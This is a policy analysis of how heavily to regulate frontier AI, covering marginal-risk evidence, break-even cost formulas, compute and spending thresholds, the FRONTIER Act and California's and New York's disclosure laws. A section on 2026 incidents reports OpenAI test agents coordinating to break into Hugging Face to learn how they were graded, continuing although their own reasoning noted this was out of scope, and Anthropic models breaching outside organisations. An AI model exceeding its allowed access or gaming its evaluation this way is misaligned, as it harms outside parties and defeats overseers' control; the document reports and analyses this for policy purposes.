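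The result of a marginal-risk test depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each of ten successive open models raises an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous project by one percentage point. Comparing each model with its predecessor shows a small added risk every time, while comparing the tenth with the world before AI shows the full ten points. Blocking the tenth model would prevent only one of those points, because the other nine models are already in circulation. A regulator deciding on a single release needs to know what blocking it would prevent, but a legislature deciding whether to regulate at all should consider the total, preferably before all ten models have been released.

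The most direct attempt to measure marginal risk comes from biology. In a randomized trial, researchers tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices do laboratory work, and found no significant uplift on the main outcome. This is better evidence than a model's high score on a written biology exam, because an attacker has to carry out the laboratory work successfully. The result also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that an attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot doesn't supply.

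A trial can miss a modest improvement when few people in either group complete a difficult task, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the effect is zero. The result also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models. It weakens the case for restricting those older models but is much weaker evidence about what an expert could do with a model from late 2026. Laboratory trials take months to run, so a legislature that insists on one before acting will usually be regulating models that people have stopped using.

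### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues, who are AI researchers, argue that the available evidence tends to understate the risks of AI, partly because companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and there may be no evidence of a rare disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

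Casper and colleagues also accuse industry of using calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. One article they criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. They found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The article now says that several authors have unlisted affiliations.

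The tobacco comparison is a reason to check who is asking for proof, but it does not show that the request is unreasonable. By 1965 scientists had linked smoking to many deaths. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and people with no financial interest in AI also doubt forecasts of them.

A better argument is that waiting does not produce the missing evidence. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later find the document. Without a duty to investigate and record risks, developers have a reason to learn less about them, and nobody may be collecting the proof that a legislature is waiting for.

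Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food manufacturer can sell. Process regulation limits how developers do their work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does for food manufacturers. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules supply evidence. They list fifteen goals for process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully met nine of these goals and that the United States had fully met one, by having a government AI institute.

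Casper and colleagues call the downside of compulsory registration practically negligible, since the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for the independent risk assessments on the same list, which require outside experts and access to confidential systems. Critics also fear that process rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Their reply depends on officials using the information in good faith, which people who worry about official discretion, such as Londoño, do not take for granted.

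Delay is most dangerous when a harm is irreversible, as an epidemic would be. But rules can also be hard to reverse. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that regulatory regimes tend to outlast the reasons for them. A 1992 US law on home taping was mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it, because personal computers changed how people copied music. The paper also suggests that barriers to nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. The California report (Bommasani and colleagues) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of the internet. Early design choices there became hard to change, so the report recommends assessing risks early. If both are right, a legislature that acts on thin evidence should choose rules it can easily repeal, or give them an expiry date.

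### The break-even probability

The cost-benefit formula for a rare disaster can be rearranged to show how likely the disaster has to be before a rule is worth its cost. Let *c* be the yearly cost of the rule, *L* the loss from the disaster, and *r* the share of the risk that the rule removes. If the disaster has a yearly probability *p*, the rule saves *r* × *p* × *L* a year on average. It pays for itself when

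p > c / (rL)

In this example, a rule costs $50 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk, so *r* is 0.2. If the loss *L* is $1 billion, the break-even probability is $50 million divided by $200 million (a fifth of the loss), or 25% a year. If the loss is $100 billion, it is 0.25% a year. The table covers other values of *L* and *r*. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Loss from the disaster | Rule removes 2% of the risk | Rule removes 20% | Rule removes 50% |
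|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never breaks even | 25% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.25% | 0.025% | 0.01% |

Recent US laws classify a risk as catastrophic starting at losses of roughly $1 billion. For a loss of that size, the rule is worthwhile only if a disaster would otherwise happen about once every four years. Two legislators who both put the yearly probability of a disaster at 1% will still disagree about the rule if one imagines a $1 billion cyberattack and the other a $100 billion epidemic.

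Public debate focuses on *p*, but nobody has measured *L* or *r* for a frontier AI rule either. The share of risk that a rule removes depends on how well officials enforce it and whether the danger comes from a developer it covers. That share may be close to zero if an attacker can use a foreign open model instead. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe at all, because authoritarian states would continue the research.

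An estimate of *c* can easily include compliance costs but omit delayed benefits. If the same rule also held up a model that would have found software flaws or helped develop a drug, and that delay cost $450 million a year, the total cost and every threshold in the table would be ten times higher. The rule that broke even at a yearly probability of 0.25% would then need 2.5%.

The risk of irreversible loss, however, is a reason for more caution. Using an average makes sense for losses a society can recover from, but a society that does not survive cannot make up the loss later. Some scholars therefore treat the cost of extinction as infinite, which would justify almost any precaution. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits of powerful AI might also be infinite, since it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both the cost and the benefits are infinite, comparing them gives no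 answer.

### Rules that produce evidence

The formula undervalues rules that mainly provide information. A register of frontier models doesn't directly stop attacks, so *r* is close to zero and the register never appears justified. But it is valuable because it helps officials make better decisions later.

Another invented example shows how large that value can be. Suppose a heavy rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the risk of a $100 billion loss. The rule breaks even if the yearly probability of that loss would otherwise be 4%. Lawmakers think the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. At the average of 5%, adopting the rule at once has an expected net benefit of $500 million a year. If lawmakers could first learn which figure was right, they would adopt the rule only at 9%, where its net benefit is $2.5 billion a year. There is a 50% chance of that, so the expected net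 benefit rises to $1.25 billion a year, which makes the information worth up to $750 million a year.

Actual incident reports and model tests would reduce the uncertainty much less than that. The lawmakers also give up $500 million in expected benefit for every year they delay the rule to gather information. An evidence rule is therefore easy to justify over doing nothing, but harder to justify over acting immediately.

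Bommasani and a larger group take this middle position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025, arguing that governments should first adopt the rules that produce evidence. Narayanan is one of the article's twenty authors, according to the reference list of *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The 2024 article had already argued that heavier measures need stronger evidence, and called for strong evidence of risk before "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues accept much the same principle, since they agree that governments may delay substantive rules when evidence is weak. The two groups differ more in how suspicious they are of delay than in which rules they would adopt first.

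In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues take a broad view of what counts as evidence. Medicine can often rely on randomized trials, but the science of testing AI models is immature, so they also count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. Accepting such evidence lets a legislature act before anyone is hurt, but it also makes the standard easier to satisfy, since advocates can usually find a historical comparison that suits them.

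Winter and Bullock would go further in preparing government. They want it to hire experts, arrange secure access to information and acquire flexible legal powers now, because all of this takes years, but to avoid rules that would slow innovation. They think a 95% chance of wasting the money is acceptable for a 5% chance of improving how a technology as important as the industrial revolution arrives. The argument depends on their premise that such AI may well appear within ten years. They apply it only to public spending, not to measures that hold back useful models.

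An evidence rule can also become a permanent excuse for not deciding, since people who wanted to wait in 2025 can treat each new report as a reason to wait for the next. The 2024 article proposed a blueprint for matching policy responses to different conditions in society, but Casper and colleagues found its milestones too vague to use. A legislature could fix the problem by specifying which findings would trigger a heavier duty and which would let an existing duty lapse.

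### What the incidents of 2026 added

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's test agents, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the models were its own. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reported that when OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", many observers saw an attempt to blame its AI for decisions its executives and engineers had made.

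Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, reviewed the attack. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. They broke into Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was grading them. Their written reasoning included a remark that the break-in was outside the intended scope, and then a decision to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. The agents did not copy their own weights out of OpenAI's systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) stresses this limit, even though it calls the incident an early example of AI that has "gone rogue".

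The attack was not an isolated case. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September OpenAI disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but the count means little without information on how serious each incident was.

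Some researchers see the attack as evidence of a much larger danger. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% in September. Both know the technology well, but these figures are personal judgments and share the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor see in all such estimates. The attack showed that agents can coordinate and cause harm that nobody ordered, but not how often a much larger harm would follow.

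MacCarthy and Beier want rules on the development process without relying on such predictions, and they call the coverage of human extinction a distraction. The companies ran badly designed experiments that caused foreseeable harm to outsiders before any customer had used the models. They write that available controls might have prevented the attack, but that no test environment can be guaranteed to contain a sufficiently capable model.

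Others think talk of rogue AI obscures an ordinary failure of management. David Hoffman, a Duke professor, blames poor governance and wants external oversight of frontier testing, according to Cahoon and Sparacino's *AI Governance* (2026). Klonick, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), warns that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He blames training that rewards models for scoring well on narrow measures, which can teach them to cheat. In November, scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed what the attack means for how government should respond, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*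 (2026).

An ordinary failure can still justify a rule. If careless testing caused the break-in, a legislature has a demonstrated harm, a known cause and some available precautions, which is about as much evidence as a light-touch advocate could ask for. That evidence supports a duty to contain and monitor models during testing. It is much weaker support for requiring a licence to train models, because the case for licensing depends on losses far larger than any in July.

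The incidents also changed the sceptics' position. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. In September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they call for urgent investment in ways to control agents. They argue that known methods would have stopped the July attack but may not be enough for more capable agents.

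They think another part of their view held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. If small failures reliably come before large ones, lawmakers can demand fairly strong evidence of danger and still act in time. Cotra is not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

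## Which developers should the rules cover?

The total burden of a rule depends on how many companies it covers as well as what it requires of them. Suppose a safety report costs $2 million to prepare. If ten developers must write one, the industry pays $20 million. If a thousand companies that adapt AI models for their customers must also write one, the total rises to about $2 billion, and most of those companies will be reporting on a danger that their products don't pose. A legislator who finds a bill too burdensome can therefore cover fewer companies without changing the duties.

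Lawmakers usually decide whom to cover by setting a threshold for some quantity and placing heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Thresholds are always somewhat arbitrary, because risk rises gradually and officials can measure assets or computation more easily than danger. Bommasani and colleagues suggest checking how early a developer can know it is covered, whether people agree on how to measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

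### Four ways to draw the line

A law can cover anyone who uses AI for a sensitive purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan. Texas legislators considered a bill of this kind, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the bill's definition of a decision was far too broad. They pointed out that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

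Use-based rules can cover all that harmless activity and still miss the dangers that arise during training or internal testing. A user is unlikely to notice that a model learned to deceive people while its developer was training it. These rules are also easy to avoid if companies decide for themselves whether their use qualifies. Bommasani and colleagues cite an AI rule in New York that had little effect for this reason.

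Thresholds based on the model usually measure training computation. Most US proposals set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and the data centre's operator may be able to check it. But models that work with different kinds of data need very different amounts of computation, so a large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous. A developer can also avoid the rules by training a model just below the threshold. Thresholds can also use training cost, as SB 1047 did alongside computation, but costs are harder to compare between developers.

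Lawmakers can instead look at the developer's size, but the ordinary measures work badly for AI. A test based on the number of employees could exempt OpenAI and Anthropic, which in 2025 were small by that standard, and cover a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. It could also miss a company like DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer whose models had worldwide influence. A company near the threshold might also try to split itself in two to avoid the rules.

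Measured capability is the criterion closest to the dangers that catastrophic-risk rules address. A law aimed at cyberattacks could cover any model that finds software flaws above a certain rate, much as US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. But AI researchers have no agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities, as chemists do for lead. A model with a high score may be useful mainly to defenders, and a weak test may miss a dangerous model. Test results also arrive after training, too late to trigger a duty about how to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought them under the law.

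### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in three years, a quarter of the usual US threshold. It would fall below the EU's threshold in the fifth year.

Computation also becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford to exceed 10^26. The same threshold can then cover large models that are no longer near the frontier and miss small ones that are as capable as today's best. Which mistake matters more depends on the law's aim. If a law aims to keep a particular capability from criminals, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that capability gets cheaper. If it aims to help officials understand the newest risks, the threshold should rise with the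 frontier.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 10^25, only the large one exceeds the US threshold, even if the small one has much of the large one's ability. A law could count the computation used to produce the training data, but it would then need rules for dividing that total among the models trained on the same data. Failed training runs and models that keep learning after release raise a similar problem.

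Developers can also improve a model's results by giving it more computation when it answers a question. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to work through a problem before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A threshold based on training computation also does not account for how many copies of a model run together. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of the danger came from hundreds of agents sharing what they had found.

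Outsiders cannot reliably count the models above 10^26 operations, because developers often don't disclose the necessary figures. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan could not tell whether o1 or its successor o3 had exceeded that threshold. A legislature that adopts it therefore knows only roughly how many models it is regulating.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training computation works best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look, and should not be used alone. The AI Act partly follows this approach. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but regulators may also consider test results, the size of the training data or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to risky models below the threshold. This flexibility makes developers less sure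 whether the law covers them, and gives officials some of the discretion that light-touch advocates distrust.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large AI companies rather than individual models. Because frontier risks are uncertain, they argue, regulation should for now mainly help the public and officials understand those risks, and a law should not require anyone to settle which models are dangerous before it applies. Only five to ten companies in the United States work at the frontier, and lawmakers can identify them by how much they spend.

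They then argue that many risks come from how a company operates. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and the other a weaker model that has that knowledge. Under a rule that covers each model separately, regulators could miss the combined risk.

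Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. US law regulates drugs one by one, since a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI companies are more like banks, since they constantly modify their models and the systems around them.

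Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It would also avoid disputes about when a modified model counts as a new one. A company could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

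The proposal specifies which developers are covered but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it would work with anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, so people who agree on which developers to cover may still disagree about almost everything else.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Their reply is fairly convincing for subsidiaries but less so for accounting, since a company has some freedom in deciding how much of a shared data centre's cost counts as research.

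They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They say the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues complained that developer thresholds can cover a big company that is only trying out AI and miss a small company that builds a powerful model cheaply. A spending test fixes the first problem but not the second.

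### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) combines a compute threshold with tests of revenue and spending. Republicans Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam introduced it on 23 July 2026. Obernolte and Trahan had earlier worked on a broader draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees.

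Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would not override stricter state laws. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may act faster than Congress.

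The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These amounts are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

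The table places three invented firms in these tiers. Their duties come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill. All three firms have trained a model above the compute threshold.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $30 million | $2 billion | $60 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $600 million | $6 billion | $45 billion |
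| Tier | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
| Report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) | No | No | Yes |

A temporary emergency order could apply to any of the three firms. A fourth firm whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would have none of these duties, however rich it was.

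The bill's spending thresholds are lower than they look, because $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample figure. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below a threshold could move into a higher tier by testing its models more thoroughly.

A company must pass both money tests to enter a higher tier, which leaves a gap. Suppose Alder's investors gave it $12 billion and it spent all of it on AI, but its revenue was only $30 million. It would stay in the lowest tier. If it didn't release its models, it wouldn't have to publish a report on them either, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents. Low revenue is a sensible reason to spare a company that cannot afford to comply, but this version of Alder could clearly afford to.

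A revenue test alone would leave a wider gap in coverage. Utah's HB 286 used the same compute threshold but reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in yearly AI spending would have been exempt from those duties in Utah, but would be "large" under the FRONTIER Act.

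The bill solves only some of the problems with compute thresholds. It counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, but it doesn't mention computation spent on producing training data or answering questions. A safety framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models. If Cedar distilled its best model into one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would remain a very large developer, but its framework would not have to cover the smaller model.

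A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. This protects small companies from an official who wants to expand the law, but only Congress could respond if dangerous models became cheap enough to train below the thresholds.

### Small firms and open models

The main argument for exempting small firms is that many compliance costs are fixed. If a full set of duties cost $10 million a year, that would be 5% of Alder's average yearly AI spending and less than 0.1% of Cedar's. Rules that take a much larger share of a small firm's budget can entrench the companies they are meant to restrain. Franklin defended the FRONTIER Act on these grounds in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), saying that tying coverage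 to research spending lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Exemptions also let an agency with few experts concentrate on the companies most likely to produce new risks.

However, a small company's model could help cause an epidemic just as deadly as one involving a large company's model. Exempting small firms adds little risk while only rich companies can build dangerous models, but the risk grows as those models become cheaper to build. The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier is a reasonable compromise for firms above the compute threshold, because they still have to publish risk assessments and report incidents but avoid the more expensive duties. It does not cover dangerous models below the threshold.

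Deciding whether the rules should cover open-weight models is harder, because the amount of computation used in training doesn't indicate how a developer releases the model. An exemption helps keep open models available to start-ups and researchers, but developers cannot recall the weights once they publish them, a trade-off that also arose in the fight over SB 1047. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

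The July FRONTIER Act defines its tiers without regard to whether a model is open. Publishing weights counts as deployment, and the bill lists it as an example of a change that may require a new report. Some duties are lighter for open developers, since the cybersecurity part of a safety framework applies only to weights that are not public.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear about a start-up that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it slightly. The bill adds the computation used for any later changes to that used for the original training, but does not state plainly whether the start-up has "trained" a frontier model. If it has, thousands of small businesses could owe reports on models they barely changed. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering a developer that modified a model only if it spent more than $10 million on the modification. A similar minimum would keep the FRONTIER Act's burden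 on the companies its sponsors say they have in mind.

How much an exemption matters also depends on how quickly other developers catch up. If public models trail the frontier by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, rules for the largest companies can help officials and defenders see new dangers early, but cannot stop a capability from spreading for long. If very dangerous capabilities spread that widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan think strict limits on who may possess powerful models could conceivably be warranted. They doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation, and would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

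## Is mandatory disclosure proportionate?

Mandatory disclosure is probably the easiest measure to justify for the largest developers, because it costs them little and leaves them free to build and release what they like. But it may not bring out the information that matters. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a disclosure law, SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

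Support for disclosure is unusually broad. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed it together despite disagreeing about SB 1047, and Kapoor and Narayanan see it as common ground with people who fear AI far more than they do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a step towards a common baseline. Agreement is weaker on the details. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope.

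### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The main duties, most of which appear in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), are:

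- Safety framework: a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
- Transparency report: every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments.
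- Internal use: a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.
- Incident reports: every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.
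- Whistleblower protection: a developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel.
- Penalties: the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Members of the public can't sue over a missing report, but an employee who suffers retaliation can.

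New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical.

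The laws still differ. According to Hochul's announcement, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three laws.

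These penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A developer that complies is probably more worried about its reputation or repeated violations than about a single fine.

### Low cost and better evidence

Large developers published safety frameworks and reports on their models before any law required it, so SB 53 mostly adds legal review and deadlines. As a hypothetical example, if ten large developers each spent an extra $4 million a year on compliance, the total cost would be $40 million. The law would justify that cost if it lowered the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.04 percentage points. A licensing regime that delayed every major release would need to lower the probability by much more to break even.

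One reason to require developers to publish what they already publish voluntarily is that they can stop. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers rate the leading developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed their criteria and the index covers much more than safety, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in behaviour. A legal duty also protects a careful company from rivals that save money by publishing less.

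SB 53 also makes developers' voluntary safety promises enforceable. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked mainly bad publicity. Now a large developer in California breaks the law if it ignores its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a published risk assessment, and other developers can copy a good precaution. Bommasani and colleagues recommend supporting public disclosure with whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. They call this approach "trust but verify".

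*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, likewise defends disclosure as a way to collect evidence before legislators choose heavier rules. The guide is well informed but not detached. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California report. After working on the guide, one contributor joined Cal OES and another joined Anthropic.

SB 53 does more to support trust than verification. It gives Cal OES no specific power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, and neither the California nor the New York law requires independent audits. An employee who sees that a published claim is false may therefore be the best check available. Protecting whistleblowers places almost no burden on an honest company. Ball and Kokotajlo's joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier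 AI development*, took the whistleblower section of SB 1047 as its starting point. But SB 53's special protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same false claim must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Speech, secrets and paperwork

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it. American courts usually accept a duty to state uncontroversial facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with NetChoice, a technology trade group, against a California law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, warns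 that companies could use "the NetChoice playbook" against the bill's transparency duties.

It is unclear how a court would treat SB 53. The law requires a developer to disclose information about its own product and precautions, whereas the NetChoice case concerned judgments about other people's lawful speech. The duty to publish risk assessments is more open to challenge than the duty to report incidents, because a prediction that a model could help cause a catastrophe is closer to opinion, while a statement that a model broke into a named company's servers on 9 July is plainly factual.

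Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets or help attackers. A report that explained exactly how a filter recognises requests about a dangerous pathogen would help people get around the filter. SB 53 mostly addresses these risks. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed, justify the removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. The greater danger may be that a company redacts whatever embarrasses it, since few outsiders can tell whether a redaction was necessary.

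Some light-touch advocates expect disclosure to lead to heavier duties. AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* attacked an early draft of the RAISE Act that combined transparency with mandatory testing procedures, regular outside audits and record-keeping. It also argued that the real danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lies in access to the materials, not in AI. AEI's later praise for mandated transparency is consistent with its criticism of the draft, because the final California and New York laws are much narrower.

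Paperwork has grown, as predicted. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, Illinois had passed a similar law with an audit duty and California had begun work on amendments. But the push in California came after AI agents broke into other companies' systems, the kind of new evidence that opponents of early regulation had asked for. New duties would be harder to defend if a legislature added them without checking whether anyone had used the reports it already received.

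### Does disclosure make weak practices look acceptable?

People who want stricter rules object that a developer can comply with a disclosure law while doing very little about safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 sets no minimum level of precaution. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The advocacy group contrasts SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act then awaiting Hochul's signature, which required reasonable safety protocols.

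In a 2023 essay, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, warned that algorithmic audits could entrench the industry's power and draw attention away from structural remedies. The same reasoning applies to disclosure. Once a company can say it complies with the state's AI safety law, customers and legislators may assume that somebody has judged its precautions adequate, when the state has only required it to publish them. That assumption could make a stronger law harder to pass.

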